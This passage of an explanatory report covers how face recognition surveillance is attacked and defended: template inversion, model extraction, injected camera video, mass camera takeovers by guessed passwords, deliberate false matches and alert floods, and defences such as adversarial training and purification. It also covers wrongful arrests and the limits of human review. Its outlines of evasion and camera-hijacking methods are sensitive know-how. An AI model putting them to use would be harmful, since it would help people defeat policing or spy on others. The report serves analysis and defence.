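Hashing, the usual protection for stored passwords, doesn't work well for face templates either. A website stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, that is hard to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and checks that the two hashes are identical. Two photographs of the same face never produce exactly the same template, and even a tiny difference produces an entirely different hash.

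An operator can stop a thief who has only the stolen templates by replacing the recognition model, because the old templates can't be compared with the new ones. A thief who has already turned the templates into portraits can still use the portraits, since the new model can process them like any other photograph. Some systems scramble templates with a secret key in a way that still permits comparison, and changing the key after a leak helps as long as the thief didn't take the key as well.

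Inversion matters less where the database also contains the original photographs, as police watchlists usually do, because a thief can copy the photographs instead of reconstructing faces from the templates. Inversion is most dangerous where an operator has deleted the photographs and kept only the templates, believing that nobody could recognise anyone from them.

### Copying a model through its answers

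In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behavior without taking the model file. The attacker submits many images to a service, records the answers and trains a substitute to reproduce them. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), the attacker needs neither the original's weights nor its training data, and the substitute can have a different design. For each new query, more sophisticated attackers choose an image that the substitute is least certain about.

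The two measures of the attack's success are accuracy, which is how often the substitute is right, and fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original. If the original is right 90% of the time and the substitute agrees with it on 95% of images, the substitute's accuracy must be between 85% and 95%. A thief who wants to sell a rival product cares about accuracy. Fidelity is more useful for planning evasion, because the attacker wants the substitute to make the same mistakes as the original.

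*Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) reports that models copied through extraction reached up to 95% of the original model's accuracy, although the original returned only a label for each image. However, these models only sorted facial expressions into a handful of emotions. A watchlist system has to distinguish between thousands of people, including some who weren't in its training photographs, so the figure doesn't show that identification models are equally easy to copy.

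*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that other researchers have exaggerated how cost-effective extraction is. Sophisticated versions can require more expertise than training a new model from scratch. But the paper presents a cheaper method and concludes that online services are still at risk. An attacker who wants to evade a particular police system may do better to buy the same commercial product, if the supplier will sell it.

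### False video behind the lens

An attacker can insert false video into a camera's feed. A recording of an empty corridor hides an intruder from both guards and software, while inserted images of a wanted man can send officers to a place he has never visited. Unlike holding a picture up to the camera, injection requires control of the camera or the link that carries its video.

An attacker who can alter a hijacked camera's video also avoids the hardest part of making an adversarial example, because they don't have to print the pattern, and lighting and distance no longer interfere with it. Even changes too small to see can reach the model intact. A check for masks or printed photographs may find nothing, because neither was in front of the lens.

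If the camera signs each frame with a secret key, the receiving computer can reject frames from elsewhere. This protection fails if an attacker controls the camera, because the camera holds the key.

### The cartel and Mexico City's cameras

Attackers have taken control of many real cameras, mostly by methods that work whether or not the camera network recognises faces. In one of the most serious cases, a person connected to the drug cartel of "El Chapo" contacted an FBI agent in 2018 and said that the cartel had hired a hacker, according to the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025).

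The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official, the assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain the phone's call and location data. The FBI said that the hacker also used the city's camera system to follow the official and identify the people the official met. According to the case agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources or cooperating witnesses.

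The audit's account of the case doesn't mention face recognition. The hacker already had the phone's location, which would have shown which cameras to watch. Face recognition could have made it easier to find the official's contacts again on other days and at other cameras when the hacker had no phone number for them.

### Fourteen thousand Dahua cameras

*Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), published on 18 August by the security company Hunt.io, describes how a single operator took over more than 14,530 devices made by the Chinese manufacturer Dahua. The campaign ran from 17 June to 22 July. Hunt.io could reconstruct it because the operator had accidentally left their working files open on the internet.

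| Way in | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed passwords | 12,324 | 85% |
| Known flaws in cameras without current updates | 1,923 | 13% |
| The manufacturer's cloud service, using serial numbers | 283 | 2% |

The operator succeeded mainly by trying a very large number of devices. Three runs in one evening against the same list of about 55,000 addresses each opened between 0% and 0.38% of them, and more than a third of all recorded runs found nothing. One unusual password opened eleven devices, probably because a single installer had used it for many customers.

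On the 1,923 cameras with known flaws, the operator added a hidden account that survives a change of the owner's password and, on most models, a factory reset. Security specialists also call such an account a backdoor, but it is an ordinary login, unrelated to backdoors in a neural network.

The operator's software saved pictures from the cameras and discarded those that were both dark and featureless. Confirmed takeovers were concentrated in Ukraine and Russia. In October, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned of further takeovers of Dahua devices, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras*. The attackers had changed settings and created unauthorised accounts, apparently through the same cloud service, whose serial numbers follow predictable patterns. The agency didn't say how many devices were affected or who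 was responsible.

Machine learning caused none of this, since weak passwords and missing updates would have exposed the same cameras even if they had only recorded video. With this access, the operator might have been able to change what the owners saw, but Hunt.io describes copied images and stolen logins, not injected video.

### The Flock camera taken apart

Flock's ordinary roadside cameras read number plates, not faces. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a group calling itself stegan0gram pulled one down from above a road and copied nearly all its data. 404 Media and WIRED analysed the files together.

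Flock had said that encryption protected its cameras. Constantin (2026), in *Why just destroy them*, reports that several storage sections were unencrypted, and that one held a key to another section containing much of the camera's video and still images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed locked. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) adds that each clip lasted one or two seconds. Logs covering about 21 days recorded roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles.

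These findings appear to contradict Flock's earlier statement that images stayed on a camera only briefly after upload. The company responded that removing its cameras was illegal and that it lacked enough detail to assess the claims. The hackers had not broken into its cloud network.

The investigators found no evidence of active face recognition, but the camera's software detects people. According to quotations in Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026), it records where a person appears in the image and a confidence score for the detection. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People Not Cars* reports that police can also search some Flock cameras for people by description, such as someone in an orange vest and a construction hat.

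A separate Flock camera, the Condor, follows people and can automatically zoom in on their faces. Schneier's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* quotes 404 Media journalists who watched Condor cameras zoom in on a woman walking her dog and film children on a playground. The automatic zoom gave any stranger watching the exposed feed a picture good enough to identify the woman, whereas a fixed camera might have shown her as a few dozen pixels.

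### What machine learning adds to a break-in

The causes are easiest to separate by imagining the same attack on a networked camera that only records.

| Attack | Access needed | Camera that only records | Added by face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning or backdoor | Training data or model file | No model to corrupt | Hidden errors wherever the model is in use |
| False watchlist entry | Write access to the database | No automatic watchlist | Missed or false alerts at every camera |
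| Template inversion | Templates, or many exact scores | No templates | Portraits of people whose photographs the operator deleted |
| Model extraction | Many queries with answers | No model to copy | A substitute on which to plan evasion |
| Injected video | Camera or video link | Misleads guards and investigators | Can also suppress or trigger alerts |
| Camera takeover | Password, flaw or physical access | Exposes live video and recordings | May expose the model and parts of the watchlist |
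| Database breach | Access to the server | Exposes footage | Also exposes names, templates and alert histories |

The last column assumes that the operator runs the face recognition. An intruder can also copy plain footage and run their own face recognition software on it. Ten years of recordings from a shop that never bought such software can then become a searchable record of who visited and when. Machine learning makes the stolen video more valuable even though it didn't cause the break-in, and the shop can't prevent this by keeping its own cameras simple.

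Theft of a template database can involve both conventional security flaws and the face recognition model. The thief gets in through a weak password or an unpatched server, as at any company. What they can do with the stolen templates depends on the model, because templates from two databases can be compared directly only if the same model computed them.

### From a stolen camera to a white-box attack

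Someone who steals a camera that computes templates on board may obtain the recognition model. They can then use that model to calculate a disguise at home, with unlimited attempts, instead of guessing how the system would respond. Having the exact model can help a great deal. In Cohen and Sharif's near-infrared tests, printed glasses worked far more often on the model used to calculate them than on closely related ones.

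The device may also contain the face detector and the alignment software, which the attacker would otherwise have to guess. Even with this software, the disguise must still work at a distance, during movement and in changing light on the street.

Constantin reports that the Flock camera ran about 20 apps built by the company, and the hackers said they were publishing their method so that others could repeat it. Somebody with the extracted detection software might be able to test a patterned car or sweatshirt against it without going past a camera. Neither 404 Media nor WIRED is known to have found anyone doing so. According to TechSpot, the software that reads number plates appeared to run on Flock's servers, so the stolen camera probably didn't contain it.

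A face recognition operator can also keep the model on a server. A stolen camera then reveals less, but the cameras have to send faces across the network, where an intruder may intercept or replace them. If the model leaks, changing passwords won't help. The operator has to replace the model on every camera that runs it, and a disguise computed using the old model may still work against the new one if the two learned similar patterns.

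## What these weaknesses mean for surveillance deployments

The people with the strongest reason to hide from a police camera are those on the watchlist, whom the police put up the camera to find. Evasion therefore makes the system miss some of the people the police most want, while it keeps working on people who do nothing to avoid it. A zero-effort test overstates the system's value because nobody in the test tries to evade it.

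The tests by Mansfield and the National Physical Laboratory both have this limit, and Mansfield also did not test how well the software recognised people wearing face masks.

Not everyone on a watchlist tries to evade recognition. Some people don't know they are on the list, and someone who missed a court date may make less effort to avoid recognition than someone wanted for murder. The damage from evasion depends on how many people try it and how often they succeed.

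### Detection under attack

A simple formula combines these two numbers with the result of a zero-effort test:

detection under attack = tested detection × (1 − share who try × their success rate)

Suppose a system detects 89% of listed people in the test, half of the listed people on the street try to evade it, and 80% of those attempts succeed. Evasion then removes 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the detections. The detection rate on the street is therefore 60% of 89%, or about 53%.

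| Share who try | 20% succeed | 50% succeed | 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 90% | 73% | 49% | 25% |

Evasion trials have produced success rates across this whole range, depending on the disguise, model and camera. Nobody has measured how many wanted people try to evade recognition, so the 53% is an illustration, not an estimate for any police force.

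The formula assumes that people who try to evade detection would otherwise have been as easy to detect as the volunteers, and that everyone else behaves like the volunteers. The success rate has to apply to a whole walk past the cameras, not to single frames. It must also count only people the system would otherwise have detected, because including the others would count their misses twice.

The starting figure also depends on the settings. It is 79% at the Metropolitan Police's usual threshold of 0.64, and falls to 47% under the same assumptions about evasion. The real figure could be below 47%, because a stricter threshold also makes dodging easier.

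The formula doesn't count people who avoid the deployment. The Metropolitan Police says it clearly signposts its deployments, so a wanted person who sees a sign can turn into another street. The police then miss that person even though the system has made no recognition error.

An average detection rate can also hide large differences between the people on a list. Suppose that ten listed people pass the van. Two are wanted for serious violence and try to evade detection, each with an 80% chance of success. The other eight have missed court dates and don't try. The average detection rate is 75%, which seems only a little worse than the test result, but the rate for the two people wanted for violence is 18%.

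### Why nobody notices a miss

Deployment logs do not record misses, so even an entry with no alerts is hard to interpret. Greater Manchester Police reported that the system raised no alerts in six hours at Manchester Airport on 15 January 2026. The entry would look the same whether nobody on the watchlist of 9,257 images passed the cameras or several people did and the system missed them all.

The same doubt applies to the London rail police's trial, which led to no arrests. That could be because few people on the watchlist used those stations, or because the system missed many of those who did.

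Operators find out about false alerts when an officer stops someone and discovers that it is the wrong person, but they get almost no information about the wanted people the system misses. If they raise the threshold, false alerts fall and the log looks better, even if the system is missing more wanted people.

An evader wearing an inconspicuous pattern can also claim that the software made a mistake. Sharif and colleagues call this "plausible deniability." The excuse is believable because ordinary mistakes are common. On the most crowded day of Mansfield's test, the system detected people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of their walks and taller people on 91%, probably because other pedestrians hid the shorter ones from the camera.

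Even where evasion is widespread, a single miss does little to prove that someone evaded the system. In the example with 53% detection, the system misses 47% of listed people, and it would have missed 11% without any evasion. Nearly a quarter of the misses are therefore ordinary errors. An investigator who finds that a camera failed to recognise a suspect still needs other evidence, such as the glasses, to show that the suspect caused the failure.

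### False matches made on purpose

An impersonator can create a false record that someone else visited a place. Suppose a man wears glasses that make the system identify him as a rival who is on the watchlist. If officers are nearby, the trick fails quickly, because they stop him and see that he looks nothing like the rival's photograph. In the 2016 experiment, the system identified one man as the actress Milla Jovovich, and any officer who stopped him would have rejected the match.

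Wearing something that makes a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else is more useful where nobody meets the wearer. For instance, investigators searching recordings weeks later might find an apparent sighting of a rival near a crime. An accomplice could also use this method to give an offender an alibi in another town. Investigators who looked at the pictures might still notice that it was a different person, unless the accomplice resembled the offender or wore good makeup.

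Some false matches happen without anyone trying to cause them, like those with the bearded man in the trial by Petrelli and colleagues. In Mansfield's retrospective searches, photographs of one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five different people in the custody database, and Mansfield could not find the reason. Someone with a face like this volunteer's may set off false alerts without wearing anything unusual.

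Attackers could also try to cause so many false alerts that operators stop taking them seriously. The normal workload is light. In Manchester city centre on 19 December 2025, operators received 14 alerts in about five hours, or one every 22 minutes. A crowd of protesters could wear shirts printed with the face of a man on the watchlist. NEC's software, as configured in Mansfield's test, ignored a second alert for the same individual within 30 seconds. If it treated every shirt as that man, this rule would limit the alerts to 120 an hour, still far more than officers could follow up on foot.

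The operators could end the flood of alerts by removing the man pictured on the shirts from the watchlist, raising the threshold or switching the system off. Removing him would help him avoid detection, while the other two options would help every wanted person in the area. No police force appears to have publicly reported a deliberate flood of this kind. Low-quality watchlist photographs can have a milder version of the same effect. Mansfield notes that they had tended to increase false alerts in earlier deployments.

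### Wrongful arrests so far

Accidental false matches have already put people in jail. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial*, Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), name 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition. The ACLU represents some of them. Its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) put the number at 15 in June, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) also counts more than a dozen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counted at least nine by March. These counts include only cases that became public, so the real number may be higher.

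At least one case beyond the 14 has since reached the news. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio. The table lists the cases whose published accounts give the most detail about what police overlooked.

| Person | Arrest | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, February 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results, which would have pointed to someone else |
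| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | Tattoos covered his arms, unlike the suspect's |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, June 2021, on Maryland warrants | She had never been to Maryland |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Kentucky, 2024 | He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | He lived more than 300 miles away, and number-plate readers had not recorded his car nearby |
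| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025, on a North Dakota warrant | She lived in another state |

Yu and Wessler also name Robert Williams (2020), Christopher Gatlin (2021), Alonzo Sawyer and Randal Quran Reid (2022), Jason Killinger (2023), Javier Lorenzano-Nunez (2024) and Beau Burgess (2025).

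None of these accounts describes a match that someone caused deliberately. The closest is the case of Kimberlee Williams. A fraudster impersonated bank customers to withdraw their money, and someone on an email list for police and private investigators ran a security-camera image of the fraudster through face recognition software, which returned Williams's photograph. The fraudster was deceiving bank staff, and there is no sign that they tried to look like Williams.

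A search for an offender's face returns an innocent lookalike when the offender isn't in the database, even if nobody has attacked the system. Investigators would therefore probably mistake a deliberate false match for an ordinary resemblance, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to cause one.

Most of the known arrests followed searches of stored images, but Killinger's case was closer to live surveillance. Wilkins reports in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest* that a camera system in Reno wrongly flagged Killinger as a trespasser with a "100 percent match" and that a police officer held him for 12 hours.

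### What human review can catch

How much protection human review provides depends on how well people compare unfamiliar faces, which is a task many do badly.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students, and years of experience made no difference.

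Lists of candidates chosen by software are harder still to judge, since every face resembles the target. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), people given such lists from a passport database made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day again did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so selection and training can help.

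The software's answer can also influence the reviewer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to judge pairs of faces and told some of them what a computer or another person had already decided. These volunteers' judgements shifted towards the earlier decision, by about the same amount whether it was attributed to a computer or a person. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's answer automation bias, but this experiment suggests that any earlier answer can have such an effect. Telling officers to be sceptical of computers may therefore not be enough.

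Fussey and Murray (2019) observed this result in six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials. Of the 42 matches they could analyse, operators rejected 16 as not credible and acted on 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and 14 of them were the wrong person. If all 16 rejections were correct, operators caught only about half of the false alerts. The software was less accurate than today's, but reviewers still do the same kind of task.

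The American cases contain similar failures. Detectives in Maryland compared the fraudster's picture with Williams's photograph and thought the two looked alike. In at least seven other cases, according to Yu and Wessler, police put the person the software had found into a photo line-up and asked a witness to choose. The software had selected that person's face because it resembled the suspect, and the other faces resembled the suspect less, so the witness's choice rested on the same resemblance and was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

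Live alerts have led to fewer known wrongful arrests in London. BBC News reports that the Metropolitan Police's system falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and that officers arrested none of them and did not stop four. After a live alert, an officer can talk to the person, who may be carrying identification, whereas a detective with a grainy picture and a name can obtain a warrant for someone hundreds of miles away without meeting them. However, SC Media reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch cites a man wrongly arrested in Britain because of a face recognition match.

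A reviewer is most likely to catch crude impersonation, because the person in the street picture and the one on the watchlist look different. A lookalike or skilful makeup may fool both the software and the reviewer. Review also fails when somebody has replaced the watchlist photograph or injected false video.

Human review of alerts can't catch dodging or detection avoidance, because neither sets off an alert. Review can also lower the detection rate further. If operators wrongly reject 5% of true alerts, the 53% detection rate in the earlier example falls to about 51%.

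### How operators respond, and who pays

An operator who suspects evasion can lower the threshold, which catches some evaders but also adds false alerts that would mostly affect people who weren't trying to evade. At a threshold of 0.56 in Mansfield's test, 22 of the 33 volunteers with a false match were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks.

British police forces have already made a similar choice with retrospective searches. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces complained that a more accurate version of the national system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use a version known to be biased. The system, which searches more than 19 million custody photographs, misidentified Black and Asian people and women significantly more often than white men. In its *Summary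 accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the Home Office said it was confident that police training and procedures protect the public from this bias, and announced an inspection of the matter.

Adding a second recognition method makes evasion harder. Gait recognition compares the way people walk, and clothing search finds people by what they wear, as some of Flock's cameras can already do. If face recognition finds 53% of listed people under attack and a second method independently finds half, together they find 1 − 0.47 × 0.5, or about 77%. But the false alerts from both methods also add up, and each method has its own weaknesses. Someone who covers their face can also change their coat, and then the failures aren't independent and the gain is smaller.

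Police can also get a better picture by scanning faces at arm's length. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 Metropolitan Police officers are trying out handheld face recognition, and objects that it lets them scan people without consent. Bad light and distance matter less at close range, and the officer can see a printed pattern or painted stripes. But handheld scanning only helps with people who have already attracted an officer's attention, and an inconspicuous disguise is meant to avoid that attention.

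*Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports plans for dozens of fixed cameras in central London that will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the force will also use more drones. Repeated exposure makes evasion harder. If a disguise works 80% of the time and the system otherwise detects 89% of people, the chance of detection on one walk past the cameras is about 18%. Over ten independent walks, the chance of being detected at least once is about 86%. The real figure would be lower, since a disguise that has fooled a model once will probably fool it again.

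Finally, the authorities can forbid people to hide their faces. Hong Kong's government banned face coverings at public gatherings in 2019, and police in England and Wales can order people to remove them in designated areas. Even without a ban, police in Romford stopped a man in 2019 who had covered his face near the cameras, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after an argument. A ban makes the simplest disguise riskier but doesn't stop anyone from wearing patterned glasses or makeup. It also affects people who cover their faces because of illness, religion, cold weather or a wish for privacy.

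People whom the software wrongly identifies suffer the most harm. Williams and Lipps each spent six months in jail. Williams also lost her job. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) reports Lipps's allegation that police had no evidence to corroborate the match. Dillon borrowed money and pledged his truck to pay for his release, and his police photograph remained online after prosecutors dropped the charges. The ACLU describes another man who lost his job, his home and custody of his children during three months in jail.

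Lawsuits may shift some of these costs to the police. In Osorio's case, the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects American officials from many claims for damages. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the case.

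### What the arrest figures show

Police forces reply that even an imperfect system finds people officers would otherwise miss. The Metropolitan Police reports that live face recognition has led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and that more than 1,400 people were charged or cautioned. About a quarter of the arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls, and more than 100 of those arrested were sex offenders.

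Face recognition can be useful even when some people evade it. A system that finds 53% of the wanted people who pass it still finds more than officers could by memory. The arrests in the Croydon pilot also suggest that many wanted people don't try to evade the system, or try and fail. Those arrested included people wanted for kidnap, rape and serious sexual assault, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

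The arrest figures don't measure how many other suspects passed the cameras undetected. The total would keep rising as the force added cameras, even if a growing share of dangerous suspects evaded them. Some of the people arrested would have been found by other means. The force reports that crime in the pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes in Croydon.

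Results from elsewhere are less impressive. Four deployments in Manchester city centre in December 2025 and January 2026 produced 40 alerts, none recorded as false, but only 13 arrests. The rail police's trial in London produced no arrests. To judge whether a deployment is worthwhile, a force would have to compare the arrests from that deployment with what the same officers and money could have achieved through ordinary police work on the same list of wanted people.

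## What evasion robustness is and how far it can be achieved

Evasion robustness is how far a system keeps giving correct answers when people whose abilities fall within stated limits try to evade it. For example, a police force that wants its cameras to catch people who hide from them needs a system that still recognises those people in patterned glasses, paint or makeup. The definition has to limit the attacker's abilities because no system could resist an unlimited attacker. Someone able to change every pixel could replace their own picture with a perfect picture of another person, and nothing in the image would show who they were.

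### A definition that names the attacker

*FACESEC*, a 2021 evaluation of face recognition models by Tong, Chen and colleagues, describes attackers by the kind of change they make to the image, their knowledge of the system, their goal (dodging or impersonation) and their capability. An attacker with enough time and money can calculate a new pattern for every photograph, while one with less of both needs a single pattern that works on many photographs.

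A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the attack and what the attacker knew about the model. A supplier could truthfully advertise a system that recognises 80% of people in printed glasses, even if it recognises only 20% of people in printed masks. The 80% would also be much less impressive if the glasses were designed by someone who knew nothing about the model.

High accuracy on ordinary photographs does not guarantee robustness. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured both for 15 face recognition models. Two of them, ArcFace and ShuffleNetV1, each judged about 99.5% of ordinary pairs of photographs correctly. To make the model accept a stranger as a chosen person, the strongest attack typically had to change the image by 0.64 of a brightness level per value for ArcFace, but only 0.39 for ShuffleNetV1, on a scale of 256 levels. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision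 in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compared two models that answer questions about pictures and found that the less accurate one lost less accuracy under attack.

Being robust to evasion is also different from being reliable in bad conditions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) lists pose, lighting, expression, age and obstructions among the ordinary causes of error. Testing reliability means sampling such conditions as they occur by chance, while testing robustness means searching for the worst change a given attacker can make. In the 2021 corridor test, for example, randomly coloured masks caused far fewer misses than masks with a calculated pattern.

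A robust model does not make the whole system secure. Even a model that recognised people in any disguise would miss a wanted woman if somebody had deleted her from the watchlist. Vassilev and colleagues write that securing an AI system requires both defences against attacks on the model and good practice in ordinary software security.

### Tested and proved robustness

Researchers can measure a model's robustness by attacking it and counting how often its output is still correct. This measure, called empirical robustness, depends on how good the attacks are. Certified robustness requires a mathematical proof that no change to a particular image within a stated limit can alter the model's output.

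*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both figures for its models. If a strong set of attacks fails to change the answer for 600 out of 1,000 images, and 400 are proven robust, the number of truly robust images lies between 400 and 600. A better method of proof could raise the lower figure. A better attack could reduce the upper one, but never below the certified figure, because no attack within the limit can succeed on an image that has a valid proof.

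The experiments in that paper used pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, at most 64 pixels wide. The face images in *RobFR* were 112 pixels wide, and proofs generally become harder as images and networks grow. Formal verification checks a network's arithmetic directly, and Vassilev and colleagues say its main limits are that it needs a lot of computation and scales poorly.

### Adversarial training

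In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. They alter each training photograph so that the model misjudges it, then correct the model using the person's real name. Yang and colleagues write the method for faces as a minimum over a maximum, which in slightly simplified form is:

min over *w* of (1/*n*) Σ [ max over |*η*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* of loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *η*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ]

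Here *w* stands for the model's weights, *x*ᵢ for one of *n* photographs, *y*ᵢ for the name of the person in it and *η*ᵢ for the change to that photograph. No value in the image may change by more than *ε*. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's search for the most damaging change. The minimum outside represents ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to minimize the damage from that change. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the training program approximates it in a few steps (nine in the tests by Yang and colleagues).

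The table compares four ways of training a face recognition model, with and without this addition. The last two columns show how much, in brightness levels, an attacker typically had to change the image values to dodge recognition.

| Training method | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, adversarial | Change to dodge, normal | Change to dodge, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 87.7% | 1.7 | 9.9 |
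| CosFace | 99.7% | 86.2% | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 88.9% | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% | 85.0% | 1.4 | 9.9 |

Attackers had to make changes about six times as large, but a change of ten levels out of 256 is still slight, and a printed pattern can alter the pixels it covers far more. Ordinary accuracy fell severely, with an error rate of 12% on pairs of photographs. That rate would make a watchlist search useless, because the search repeats the comparison thousands of times for each passer-by. *PROVES* (2021) found a similar loss of accuracy in another face model, where adversarial training raised false positives from 0.1% to 7%.

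More recent work has reduced this drawback. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) further trained existing face models to resist semantic edits, in which an image generator slightly changes a person's apparent age, pose or lighting. They also included unaltered photographs in the training data. The table shows how often a ResNet model still matched two pictures of the same person after an attacker with full knowledge of the model had edited one of them.

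| Strength of the edit | First photo set, normal | First photo set, StyleAT | Second photo set, normal | Second photo set, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| Medium | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Strong | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |

The training helped most against medium edits and hardly at all against strong ones in the second set. At the highest strength, people also found it much harder to tell that the two pictures showed the same person, so some of these failures do not reflect a weakness in the model.

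Ordinary accuracy looks better than in 2020, but the test was small. The first set had 216 pairs, so the difference between 99.1% and 99.5% is a single pair. The threshold also allowed one false match in 100 comparisons, which is far too many for a watchlist of 10,000. The results don't show whether the hardened model would stay as accurate at a police threshold. Vassilev and colleagues think some trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent.

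Training each model took about four days on eight graphics processors, after about nine processor-days of preparation. The researchers tested the models against digital attacks only and give no formal guarantee of robustness. In the physical tests with near-infrared cameras described earlier, extra training of this kind made impersonation harder but barely affected dodging, which a wanted person needs to avoid being recognized.

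### Detecting and cleaning altered images

An operator can leave the recognition model unchanged and put another program in front of it. A detector tries to tell whether somebody has altered the image, while a purifier tries to remove the alteration. Some systems purify only the images that a detector has flagged because, as Kilany and Mahfouz explain, purifying unaltered images can lead the system to reject the right person.

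A detector doesn't identify the person. Shapira and colleagues also point out that many edits, such as beauty filters, are harmless. The equivalent on a street would be unusual glasses or heavy makeup. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary faces, a crowd of 50,000 would produce 500 warnings, compared with the 12 alerts at Oxford Circus.

Shapira and colleagues tested a purifier called DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version. DiffPure raised the share of correct matches by up to 36.6 percentage points against one type of semantic edit, but lowered it by up to 6 points against the type the researchers had developed themselves. Simpler filters, such as blurring and JPEG compression, raised the share by at most 6 points against the researchers' type. A purifier may therefore make matching less accurate when the attacker uses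 a method its designers did not expect.

Many systems have a detector for masks and printed photographs. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) compares large pre-trained networks for this task, emphasizing conditions unlike those in training. But a living person wearing patterned glasses might pass such a check, since the face is real.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is, in general, equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a reliable detector would be as hard to build as a robust model.

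### Why many published defences failed

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Many researchers tested their new defences only against existing attacks, which were not designed to beat them. Vassilev and colleagues describe two later studies in which researchers designed attacks for particular defences. The attacks in one study bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and those in the other defeated 13 defences of various kinds.

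Some of these defences had only made the attacker's calculation harder. Suppose a program rounds every brightness value to one of eight levels before the model receives the image. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the attacker's software can't calculate which changes would help. The model itself is as vulnerable as before. An adaptive attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation during the calculation, finds a pattern and then uses it on the real system.

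JPEG compression can appear to work as a defense if it is tested only against a weaker attack. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a common step-by-step attack had to change the image by 1.36 levels per value to dodge a model protected by compression, but by at most 0.91 for any of the 15 unprotected models. A stronger attack needed only 0.75 against the protected model, which was within the range for unprotected models.

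Even a defence that helps can look much better against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Shapira and colleagues attacked a hardened version of a second model, RepVGG, with the strongest version of an edit that they had not used in training. The hardened model still matched 88.9% of the pairs when the attacker knew only the original model, but this fell to 50% when the attacker knew the hardened one. A passer-by may know only the original model, while someone who has taken the model from a stolen camera may know the hardened one.

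*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences for software that locates objects in images, but one defence, called PAD, remained largely unaffected. Another, which cleans images with a random process, was harder to attack than a similar method with less randomness. These results concern objects, not faces, and they show only that PAD resists the attacks tried so far.

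### Defences against patches

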